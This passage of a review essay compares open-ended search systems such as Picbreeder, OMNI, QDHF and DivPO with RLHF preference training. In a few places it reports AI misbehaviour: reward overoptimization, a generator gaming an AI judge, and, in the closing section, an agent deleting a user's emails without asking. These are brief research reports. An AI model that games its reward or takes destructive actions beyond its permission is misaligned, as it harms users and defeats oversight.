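Some designers have tried to widen the screen itself. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, built EvoEco, an art program in which small simulated agents wander over a grid and colour it. The user sees 16 images and picks one. On average about 13 of the next 16 images are descended directly from that pick, and most of the others come from crosses between other images. The program reserves one place for a special search, and each user got one of three kinds:

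- Random search inserted a completely new image.
- Distance search made 160 mutants and inserted the one least like the images in a memory of about 12,000.
- Creativity search made 16 candidates and gave each of them ten mutated children. It inserted the candidate with the most children in a region of image space where the memory had nothing.

The creativity measure rewards an image for what it can lead to, so it is an attempt to detect stepping stones. It describes each image with only three numbers, which measure the spread of hue, the spread of saturation and the variety of brightness.

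People found EvoEco online or in a Melbourne gallery, used it to breed new generations for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. Kowaliw and colleagues obtained 96 usable responses. Half the users stopped before their tenth generation. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where lower is better.

| | Random search (30 people) | Creativity search (41) | Distance search (25) |
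|---|---|---|---|
| Final image: appealing | 2.31 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Final image: creative | 2.76 | 2.58 | 2.86 |
| Final image: novel | 2.34 | 1.89 | 2.58 |
| Suggested images: appealing | 2.73 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Suggested images: creative | 2.77 | 2.23 | 3.13 |
| Suggested images: novel | 2.72 | 2.42 | 3.43 |

Creativity search had the best average on every scale, and 55% of its users felt they could control the quality of the images, compared with 31% for random search and 40% for distance search. Kowaliw and colleagues conclude that creativity search significantly improved how creative and novel people found the system.

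The evidence against distance search is fairly good, with p-values of 0.02 or less on three scales. The evidence against random search is weak because only two of the six differences came close to significance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09), and chance alone would produce one or two results of that size across six scales with three comparisons each. One of the two is also the final image's "novel" score, but that scale was worded on the questionnaire as "interesting" or "dull".

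It is also unclear how the creativity search would have worked, since users hardly ever picked the images it inserted. Kowaliw and colleagues suggest that these images helped through their children, but an image that nobody picks can have children only if the program happens to cross it with another. The study also can't show that the screens became more varied, because it measured how people rated the process rather than how much the images differed. The poor ratings for distance search suggest that people don't want difference for its own sake. Distance search kept offering images unlike anything seen so far, which tended to undo the direction the user had chosen.

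EvoEco also had a history panel that let users return to any earlier pick. They rarely did, though the panel was separate from the main grid and may have been easy to overlook. Saved results add little variety to a session if the user never goes back to them.

### Human taste or storage?

Picbreeder's archive avoided this problem because the people who returned to old pictures mostly hadn't made them. A newcomer could branch from someone else's picture of a planet without being attached to the work that led to it. RLHF as usually practised has no such branching step. Each round of training changes the same policy, and answers it no longer gives drop out of use, even if the developers keep an old copy of the model.

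Storage seems to account for most of the difference in variety, but this is a judgment, because none of these experiments varied the selector and the storage separately. A human selector doesn't preserve variety within a run, since the options on the screen narrow as soon as the user chooses one parent. If Picbreeder had kept only its latest picture, it would have been no more varied than one session. The language model Olmo 3 lost much of its variety through imitation, without any human choice between answers.

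Under either method, a shared taste for the familiar makes people's selections less varied. Differences between people increase variety, but only if the system lets those differences lead to different results. A very large archive could still have little variety if one person filled it.

Comparing an archive with a policy also favours the archive, because an archive can only grow. Developers could build an archive too, by storing answers from every version of every model. The similarities between models suggest that it would contain many near-duplicates, though the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* leaves the number uncertain.

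A policy trained on Picbreeder's picks might well become as narrow as a language model. Pooling the picks would turn a slight common preference for faces into a higher score for faces, and a weak KL penalty would let the policy produce mostly faces. Woolley and Stanley, Huizinga and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test this in their work on Picbreeder. They used finished pictures and networks and trained no policy on users' choices. A test would need a record of which pictures were on the screen at each pick. Researchers could then train one policy on everyone's picks and a separate one for each user, and compare the variety of both with the archive. If only the shared policy were narrow, the cause would be merging people's choices. If the separate policies together were just as narrow, the cause would be the choices themselves or the training, and repeating the test with a stronger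 KL penalty would help to tell which.

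## Can a model trained on human preferences replace the human selector?

Experiments on human selection are slow. Picbreeder's users took three years to make about 155,000 selections, and researchers could not rerun those years with a different front page. Since 2023, several research groups have replaced the user with a general-purpose AI model. Earlier user models learned one person's taste from that person's choices, whereas the newer selectors learned from vast amounts of human writing and images, and developers trained many of them further on human preferences. The newer selectors model people in general, so in this respect they are closer to an RLHF reward model than to a live selector.

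A model can save a human selector hours of work. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved soft-bodied virtual robots using Gemma 3, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), as the selector. They asked it which of two robots moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly", among other words. Each generation needed 30 parents and a run lasted 50 generations, so a run required about 1,500 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, the pace of Christiano's contractors, a person would need one to two hours per run without a break, and the experiment had 25 runs. The model saw four snapshots of each robot, and its choice counted only if it picked the same robot again after the two had swapped places.

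In a smaller test, people made the selections for some of the words. They got noticeably tired, and their individual choices only partly matched the model's, but the robots they bred were similar to the model's in shape and movement. The model's judgments weren't very specific. Robots bred to move "weirdly" and "dynamically" both tended to expand their bodies in large movements, so the model may have rewarded visible motion for both words.

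### Asking a language model what is interesting

Another reason to use a model, besides human fatigue, is to choose tasks in open-ended learning, where an AI agent practises one task after another. A robot in a kitchen could spend forever successfully learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly different positions, but few of these arrangements would be worth the time.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that no formula has captured this difference. A search rewarded for novelty can produce endless results that differ only superficially, which is Goodhart's law again. But people write constantly about what interests or bores them, so a language model trained on that writing should have picked up some of their judgment. OMNI uses it as follows:

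1. The program keeps a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate on each task. The gap between the two, after some adjustments, is the agent's learning progress. Tasks with more progress get more training.
2. A language model receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting.
3. The program multiplies the training share of every boring task by 0.001.

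The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They started with 15 tasks they considered interesting. They then added 90 repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 tasks it could learn, the repeats would take up 86% of its training without the filter and 0.6% with it.

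The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with GPT-3 as the judge, nine when learning progress alone guided its training, and three when the program drew tasks at random. In a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, GPT-4 generated the tasks itself, and the agent learned 13, compared with two and none under the other methods.

In Crafter, GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as the correct ones, but the researchers had decided beforehand which labels were correct. The result shows that a language model can recognize a repeat, which is easier than judging which of two new tasks is more worthwhile. The result also may not depend on preference training, because the paper cites the GPT-3 of 2020, which OpenAI had not yet trained with RLHF.

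Zhang, Lehman and colleagues also warn that their own judge's verdicts might stop indicating what is interesting if developers trained a task generator to get favorable ones. As a remedy, they propose open-endedness with human feedback, which applies the RLHF method to judgments of interest. People keep rating the judge's choices, and developers retrain it as often as necessary.

### Systems that run without people

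*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes each new task as code for a physics simulator, starting from similar tasks in an archive. In a second call, a model compares the new task with the nearest stored tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The archive keeps both solved and failed tasks, so it supplies stepping stones as Picbreeder's did.

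The complete system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without any request for interesting tasks. However, each version ran only three times, too few for an exact form of the significance test to give a p-value below 0.05. In a second comparison, with five runs each, the researchers counted the new tasks that the agent learned and that a language model rated as interesting. This count favors a system built to produce tasks that a model rates as interesting. The study also reports 72.7% agreement with 50 human participants, but only on whether the robot had completed its task.

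Newer systems extend the method to other kinds of search. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses language models as judges to evolve towards qualities that people can describe but not compute, and presents this as a way to automate interactive evolution. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, a model looks at what has evolved so far in an artificial-life simulation and proposes the next target. No person sets these targets, and they tend to become more complex.

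### Do models and people agree?

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence on stories and opinions in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. They ran the quality-diversity algorithm MAP-Elites with language models. One model rewrote stored texts, and another judged each text's quality and kind, such as whether a story about a spy and a politician was closer to romance or horror.

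Human raters then judged samples without knowing which method had produced them. For texts from the full system, a rater and the AI model agreed on the kind of text 83% of the time, and two raters agreed 80% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement about quality. Averaged over all five methods tested, the rates were 74% and 73%, so the model agreed with a person about as often as a second person did. The raters were co-authors and colleagues, who may be more alike than strangers.

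The AI judge's quality scores mostly matched human ratings, but the match weakened for the texts it scored highest, between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had begun to overoptimize, finding phrasings that earned high scores without making the text better.

The system's advantage is also smaller when people rate the texts. The search clearly beat simply asking for many texts with the same three examples in the prompt when the AI judge did the scoring. On a combined measure of quality and variety based on human judgments, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.772 and 0.767, and people rated the simpler method's texts higher on average.

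In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting they found math competition problems, from 0 to 100, and gave the same problems to 12 language models. The models' average ratings accounted for 48–78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. Ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would have.

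The models did worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. Turning one half of the human ratings for a problem into the other half would take an average shift of 9.5 points per rating, compared with 12 to 22 points for turning a model's ratings into the human ones. A pool of four models did as well as the human halves, and pools chosen on some of the problems still did well on the rest. The study used only 18 problems, but the pattern matters for open-ended search because a person with unusual taste may be the one who notices a stepping stone.

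The models' interest ratings also rose and fell almost in step with their difficulty ratings. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, a problem's difficulty rating accounted for at least 90% of the variation in its interest rating, compared with 47% for the average person. A search that used such a model as its selector would drift towards hard problems whether or not people found them interesting. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) likewise reports both agreement and divergence between people and GPT-4o on which everyday images are interesting.

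### Rebuilding Picbreeder with AI users

None of these studies replaced the people in an open-ended system while keeping the rest of it in place. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, came closest by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models as its users. Most of their runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each session begins with a sample of 100 pictures from the shared archive, drawn in equal parts from the top-rated, the best new, the most branched, the latest and a random selection of the rest. The model branches from one of these pictures or starts from scratch. It then breeds pictures using much the same controls that Picbreeder users had. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title. Other copies of the model, with no record of earlier sessions, rate the pictures in the archive from 1 to 5.

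Every setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions. Each run involved roughly 40,000 selections, about a quarter as many as Picbreeder's users made in three years. The model works faster than people, but an archive of 10,000 pictures costs around $10,000 if the model keeps a full record of each session. The team spent about $150,000 in all.

The researchers compared the archives with four measures:

- **Semantic recall** asks how well the archive depicts familiar things. For each of 1,824 nouns, a network that places words and pictures in one space finds the closest picture. The measure sums up how close these matches are. The paper defines it as a distance, but its table treats higher values as better.
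- **Visual coverage** measures how widely the pictures spread. The program picks 100 pictures that are as different from one another as possible, then finds the radius at which equal spheres around them contain the whole archive.
- **Semantic coverage** does the same with one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **Tree balance** measures how evenly descendants are spread over the family tree. It is low when users keep branching from the same few pictures.

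By default, the model received its previous turn as well as the current one, made no random choices and had no special personality. The table gives the average for each setting.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% of choices random | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
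| 50% random | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Two earlier turns | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| Ten earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
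| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| No model, everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The default archives score lower than the human archive on every measure, and on both kinds of coverage they barely beat unselected pictures. The model's selections did make the pictures more recognizable, raising semantic recall from 0.080 to 0.087, compared with 0.089 for the human archive.

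At a radius of 0.6, coverage is 101, meaning that the archive contains 101 pictures that are all at least 0.6 apart. Adding near-copies of them doesn't change this number, so an archive of 2,000 pictures could consist mostly of foxes and still score well. Random patterns can also score well, because they can differ from one another without depicting anything.

### Whims, memory and soda cans

The default archives contained many foxes, along with fishbones and dozens of tiny variations on other forms. The model usually kept branching from one clear favourite. Earle and colleagues compare the ancestry of two cars. The car people selected descended from a face, an eye and a frog, while the car the model selected descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Earle and colleagues picked these two lineages because their endings were similar, so the comparison illustrates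 the smaller steps they noticed in the model's lineages but does not measure them.

Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones raised coverage without lowering recall. Earle and colleagues had expected something like this because people sometimes choose on a whim. More randomness made the pictures harder to recognize. Even when every selection within a session was random, some pictures were recognizable because the model still chose where to branch and rated the archive.

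Memory had a less consistent effect. Without it, the model often published duplicates. Remembering one earlier turn largely prevented this, but remembering ten made coverage on the visual measure worse than having no memory. Several of the ten-turn runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda-can lids. Earle and colleagues suggest that the model fell into "auto-sycophantic loops", in which its record of earlier choices reinforced its existing aims. The term is an analogy, since there was no person to please. Remembering the whole session worked better, but the prompt for that setting also told the model to explain what was new about each picture, which may account for the improvement.

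The loop may also run through the archive. Every picture in the top-rated list on the team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, is a soda-can lid with a perfect rating of 5. The raters were copies of the model that made the lids, though they couldn't see the sessions that produced them. Their high ratings put the lids in front of later sessions, which could branch from them. Picbreeder's front page had a similar effect, but its ratings came from people with different tastes.

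### A thousand personalities

To imitate a crowd, the researchers had another Gemini model write 1,000 short personality descriptions. One describes someone who looks for the yellow of lemon rind, and another describes someone who acts like a bored teenager. Each session received one at random. With the 1,000 descriptions, visual coverage rose to 0.665, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between the default and the human archive. Semantic coverage reached 0.734, which matches the human archive's 0.730 within the variation between runs.

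Ten personalities didn't help the way 1,000 did. Each of the ten could find its own earlier pictures in the archive sample and continue from them, and one that liked terracotta published a large set of almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, a session would rarely see pictures made to its own taste and probably had to branch from another personality's. Earle and colleagues think having to do this may be what helped.

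In these archives, 10–20% of the pictures are dense, mostly grey patterns that don't look like anything. Such patterns rarely occur under the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to mislead a network. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compares them to the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. A model prompted with "jealousy" or "the smell of cinnamon" may accept a texture that no person would connect with either.

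In an archive of 2,000, that share comes to 200–400 pictures, and the coverage figures depend on only about 100. The patterns could therefore account for much of the gain, especially in semantic coverage, if the captioning model describes similar noise in many different ways. Removing them and recalculating both measures would show how much of the gain remains. Until somebody does that, the only established result is that the archive's scores equal those of the human archive.

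### Does preference training explain the gap?

The experiment can't establish whether preference training caused the repeated favourites. Preference training is known to narrow what language models write, and raters' typicality bias is a possible mechanism, but Earle and colleagues had no base model to compare with. Gemini also differs from a person in many other ways, such as not getting bored with foxes or coming back a week later with a new interest. In addition, the default runs repeated one selector 2,000 times, while the human archive came from many people. A single person working through 2,000 sessions might also have produced a narrow archive.

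Comparing models doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in size, design and training data as well as in how their developers used human preferences. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes, while two smaller Qwen models produced little but noise.

The conditions also differed from the original site's. The model's prompt gave it the goal of evolving pictures that resembled "familiar real-world objects", whereas Picbreeder's users could pursue whatever they liked. That instruction could favour foxes and soda cans over odd shapes that lead to other kinds of pictures. The model had to work for 20 generations because it otherwise published almost at once, while many human sessions were shorter. People could also browse the whole archive and read its titles. The drawing method may differ slightly too. The paper's list of node functions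 omits Picbreeder's Gaussian, although the cosine can also produce symmetrical pictures.

The human archive had years to grow. It is also a single archive, so nobody knows how much a second Picbreeder would have differed. The researchers' copy holds 9,758 pictures, but the table doesn't give how many pictures its human row is based on. The comparison probably used equal numbers, because another part of the paper shows the human archive after 2,000 sessions. If it used the full collection, part of the human lead would come from the archive's size, since extra pictures tend to raise both coverage and recall.

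Earle and colleagues took the network behind a skull picture that had evolved under AI selection and changed its weights one at a time, as Kumar and colleagues had done. The picture changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, unlike the copy trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or winked an eye, as some did in the skull that people bred. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from evolving step by step through an archive, whether a person or an AI selects, though the evidence is a single skull, cruder than the one people bred.

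To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers could run the same system with versions of one vision-language model saved before and after that training. The earlier version might not follow instructions well enough to reply in the required format, so they could read each version's choice from the probability it assigns to each picture's number. If only the later version kept making the same few choices, preference training would be the likely cause.

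## What can preference learning take from open-endedness research?

Open-endedness researchers have had to keep many different results at once. Some of their methods could change what RLHF developers ask raters, what they show them, and what they do with the outputs nobody preferred. Several groups have tried such changes, though mostly on simulated robots and often with a program in place of the human judge.

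### Asking people what is different

Designers of a quality-diversity search usually decide by hand which differences count, for example by sorting maze-running robots by where they stop. That is harder for pictures, because nobody has a good formula for how much two pictures differ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, proposed learning one from human judgments, much as RLHF learns a reward. Their method, QDHF, works as follows:

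1. A person looks at three results and says which of two is more like the third, the reference.
2. The program reduces each result to a point on a map, usually with two dimensions. It adjusts the map so that results people find similar lie close together.
3. MAP-Elites divides the map into a grid and keeps the best result it finds for each cell.
4. The program collects new judgments on what the search has found, redraws the map and continues. It draws the map four times, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run.

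The map is trained to reduce this loss:

loss = max(0, m + distance from reference to the more similar result − distance from reference to the other)

Here m is a fixed margin. If m is 1, the result judged more similar lies 3 units from the reference, and the other lies 2 units away, the loss is 2. The loss is zero when the result judged more similar is closer to the reference by at least 1 unit. The similarity judgment doesn't affect the quality score, which comes from a separate source.

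Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on a ten-jointed robot arm and a robot in a maze. A program simulated the human judge by comparing where the arm's tip or the robot ended up. It produced 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze. The researchers could then count how many cells each search had filled in a grid of true positions.

| Source of the map | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
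|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| Judgments, map redrawn during the search | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| Judgments, map drawn once at the start | 62.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 24.4% |
| No judgments (best of four versions) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 23.7% |

When the program redrew its map, the search found almost as many positions as one that used the true positions. The search did much worse when the program drew the map only once, from random results. In the maze, it then found fewer positions than the best version that used no judgments. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start.

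In the maze, QDHF's final archive filled only about half as many cells as the one built with true positions. MAP-Elites keeps only the best result in each cell, so when the map wrongly puts two different positions in the same cell, the archive loses one that the search had already found. Wrong judgments make this worse. When the researchers reversed 20% of the judgments for the arm, the archive's coverage fell from 60% to 38%.

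One image-generation experiment searched for random inputs to Stable Diffusion that gave good and varied pictures, without retraining the generator. A model called CLIP scored how well each picture matched the prompt. Another model, DreamSim, replaced the live human judge and supplied 10,000 similarity judgments, having been trained on 20,000 image triplets labelled by people. At three to five seconds per judgment, a person would have needed 8 to 14 hours.

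The comparison method generated 2,000 random pictures and kept the 400 with the best CLIP scores. QDHF's pictures matched the prompts about equally well, and the average distance between them was 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the other method. DreamSim also measured that distance, so it isn't an independent test. The user study is better evidence. For each of 100 prompts, 50 people compared two grids of 16 pictures without knowing which method had made them. They judged QDHF's grid more varied in 67% of comparisons, against 25% for the other, and preferred it in 58%, against 32%. With prompts that combined two objects, such as "a red boat and a blue car", people found QDHF's pictures more accurate in 53% of judgments, against 41%. The generator often gives an object the wrong colour, and more varied attempts give it more chances to get both colours right.

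People didn't always prefer the more varied grid. For images of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people thought QDHF's grid was more varied, but more than half preferred the other grid. Similarity judgments show which differences people notice, but those may not be the differences they care about. None of the three QDHF experiments learned its measure of quality from human preferences, so they don't show how QDHF would work with an RLHF reward model.

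Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at the same time in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. A judge looks at three results and names the most similar pair and the most different pair. This ranks all three pairs, so one answer carries up to 2.6 bits of information instead of 1. The method then learns from the answers using a Bradley–Terry formula, with the similarity of a pair in place of an output's score.

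They tested it on four simulated walking robots, using 25,000 triplets that a program judged by how long each foot touched the ground. The learned measure ranked all three pairs correctly in 31–72% of test triplets, depending on the robot, compared with 17% for guessing. With Ding and colleagues' loss, the figures were 31–61%. The comparison used only that loss and didn't redraw the map during the search, so it doesn't test QDHF as a whole. Ranking more triplets correctly didn't always improve the search. On one robot, a simpler version that ranked 35% of triplets correctly ended with a total score 60% higher than a version that ranked 56% correctly.

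### Preferring the rare good answer

Preference training can narrow what a model writes, and QDHF leaves the model as it is. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tried to train variety into the policy itself. Their method, DivPO, changes which pairs of answers direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from:

1. The policy writes many answers to the same prompt, 100 in the story experiments, and a reward model scores them.
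2. The program counts every answer near the top score as good and every answer near the bottom score as poor. "Near" means within a set percentage of the range between the two.
3. It takes the rarest good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on that pair.

The method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers when the percentage is zero. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the policy, uncommon words, or a rating from another language model.

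The three metaphors for time show how DivPO could counter typicality bias. The river scored 0.18 points higher than the weaver because it was more familiar, though both were equally good, so ordinary DPO would train the model towards the river. If the worst answer scored 2 points below the river, a DivPO setting of 10% would count every answer within 0.2 points of the top as good, including the weaver. DivPO would then train the model towards the weaver because it is rarer.

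In the first experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters invented people, giving each a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people with each trained model and calculated the number of different names, places and jobs as a share of the valid outputs. The average share was 24% before training. After training on freshly generated answers, it was 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the gap between the last two figures in percentage points, and the relative increase was more than sixfold. The reward in this task checked only the format, so an invented city would have passed.

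The second experiment asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At a setting of 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more different words than DPO's, and their reward-model score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote 16 one-paragraph stories per title from each method's lists. The gain was much smaller in the finished stories:

| Source of the word lists | Different words in the stories | Reward-model score |
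|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At 30%, the stories had 15% more distinct words than with DPO. Counting words also doesn't measure whether the plots differ, which was a problem with measuring vocabulary in Olmo 3's stories too.

No people judged the quality of these stories or lists. The reward model that chose the training pairs for the word lists also scored the results, so the experiment can't detect overoptimization against that model. DivPO may even encourage it, because if the reward model gives a high score to a bad but unusual answer, DivPO favors that answer for being unusual.

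Developers can also reward variety directly or change the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In work that Lanchantin and colleagues review, Cideron and colleagues rewarded a music generator for producing varied pieces. Another group compared ways of measuring how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual KL divergence gave the best accuracy but the least variety, and reversing its direction gave the most variety with some loss of accuracy.

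### Giving raters an overview

A breeder sees a whole screen of candidates, whereas an RLHF rater usually sees two outputs chosen by the program. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that shows many clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The user can click on a single clip or a whole branch of similar ones, put two groups side by side and say which is better. Lines across the chart mark past comparisons and suggested new ones, which are chosen where the predictions of three reward networks differ. The chart hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the user.

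If the user prefers a group of six clips to a group of four, the program records six preferences, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Recording all 24 pairs often left the trained robots stuck with poor behavior, a problem similar to the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues encountered when using rankings.

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's announcement, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, says the robots performed "up to 60% better". In the paper, this figure is an average from one small experiment. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning each trained a one-legged robot twice, spending 21 minutes with each interface. Robots trained with the new interface earned an average true reward of 1,043, about 61% more than the 648 earned with ordinary pairs.

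The new interface produced the better robot for seven of the ten people, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for this result. One of the interface's robots scored over 2,500, and the other nine averaged less than 900.

People also gave 87% more preferences in the same time, but one group comparison counts as several preferences, so they didn't necessarily make more decisions. Their error rate was 10.8% with groups, compared with 12.8% with pairs. The researchers could measure errors because they had told everyone to reward movement to the right first and then height. The experiment therefore tested how well people can teach a fixed goal and provides little evidence about taste.

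The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 69.34%, from simulated users on six tasks. This appears to be a difference on a rescaled score rather than a ratio, because the percentages reported for the three methods add up exactly. The simulated user of the new interface chose its comparisons by looking up the true rewards, on the assumption that a person browsing the chart would notice the full range from bad to good. When every method got the same number of preferences, the new interface no longer did significantly better than ordinary pairs. Comparing groups without browsing did worse than ordinary pairs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting people choose what to compare, if real users choose as well as the simulated one.

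Some participants found the new interface more tiring, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time. They doubt that the chart would scale to language models. Text would also take longer to compare, since people can take in a robot's fall at a glance but would have to read 200 answers one by one.

### Letting the user ask for something new

A better view of the candidates doesn't help if they are all alike. In the breeding program from *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, the user selects some of the 12 robots on the screen, then presses *Step* to breed ordinary offspring, *Novelty* to search for novel descendants, or *Optimize* to improve the selected robots at reaching the exit of a maze. The program measures a robot's novelty by the average distance from its final position to the 15 nearest positions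 recorded so far.

Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times. They made about 30 choices per solution and used *Novelty* most, for 48% of choices in the easier maze and 59% in the harder one. *Optimize* accounted for 22% and 12%. The number of robots the program had to test fell sharply:

| Method | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| User with three buttons | 6,729 | 7,481 |
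| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

Being able to see the way out does not fully explain the users' advantage. In the last row, an automatic search rewarded for following the right route still needed more than three times as many tests as the users did. The users may have noticed other useful signs, such as whether a robot turned smoothly. The paper's introduction gives an eight- to tenfold saving in clock time, but in its detailed results the users were 2.8 times as fast as novelty search in the easier maze and 3.5 times as fast in the harder one.

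In RLHF, a rater who finds two answers equally dull could ask for a different kind of answer instead of choosing between them. Letting the rater decide when to do this may matter, because EvoEco's users gave poor ratings to the version that kept inserting unusual pictures without being asked. In the mazes, users asked for novelty while exploring and could switch to optimization once a robot was close to the exit.

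A map learned from similarity judgments, as in QDHF, could measure how much two text answers differ. The maze experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because its users had a clear goal and an exact measure of difference.

### Going back to what scored badly

Most of Picbreeder's top-rated pictures had parents that weren't top-rated. If RLHF developers kept an archive, as Picbreeder did, they could return to a result that scored badly and develop it in another direction.

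Researchers have tried part of this with the outputs of language models. Bradley, Dai and colleagues' archive could keep a low-scoring text if no other text of the same kind scored higher, though people saw little benefit in the results. OMNI-EPIC's archive keeps failed tasks. Both systems store outputs without changing the language models that produce them.

The case for archiving the policy itself rests on an analogy with Picbreeder. Developers could save versions of a model throughout RLHF and later resume training from one that scored lower but answered differently. Storage would be manageable. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 7,500 versions, about as many as Picbreeder's published pictures in 2010, would need 120 terabytes. Finding out what each version does well would be harder, because people would have to read many answers to judge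 a policy, while a Picbreeder user can judge a picture at a glance.

It is also unclear how often a poor answer is a stepping stone to a better one. A wrong date rarely leads to the right one, but a failed story might contain a character worth keeping. Developers could test the idea by resuming training from several old versions of a model and comparing the results with those from the same amount of extra training on the latest version.

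### Control and creativity

People often want an assistant to be dependable. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs the correct answer every time, not an unusual one. A company that has tested a model also wants it to behave after release as it did in the tests. On this view, developers have good reason to train exploration out of a model.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a related tension in open-ended searches that produce AI agents. Designers of an ordinary search reward something close to what they want, whereas designers of an open-ended search set up incentives that they hope will lead there indirectly, which makes the outcome harder to control. The paper's example is biological evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues value this independence because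 people have also used it to pursue justice and knowledge, but it means that designers can't infer an agent's aims from the incentives that produced it.

Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, an agency decides what scientists study and whom they tell. The controlled society will probably discover less, while the free one may publish a way to make a biological weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest looking for regularities in open-ended systems that would make the results easier to steer, but they don't say where the balance between freedom and control should lie.

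Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. For an observer whose knowledge stays fixed, such a system must always go on to produce something harder to predict. A safety check on today's results may therefore not cover later ones. One of their examples is an AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. This example is less convincing, because a system with no drive towards novelty could make the same mistake.

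The objection is much weaker if the exploration takes place during development. Raters can compare a wide range of outputs while the developers train a policy that gives its best answer every time. QDHF produces a collection that people can inspect before they use any of it. The objection applies more strongly to DivPO because it changes the policy that users will interact with. Suppose a model gets a sum right 80% of the time, and the reward model scores a neat wrong answer almost as highly as the right one. DivPO could then train the model towards the wrong answer because it is rarer. Developers could avoid this by using DivPO for stories and, for sums, either ordinary DPO or a reward that a program can check.

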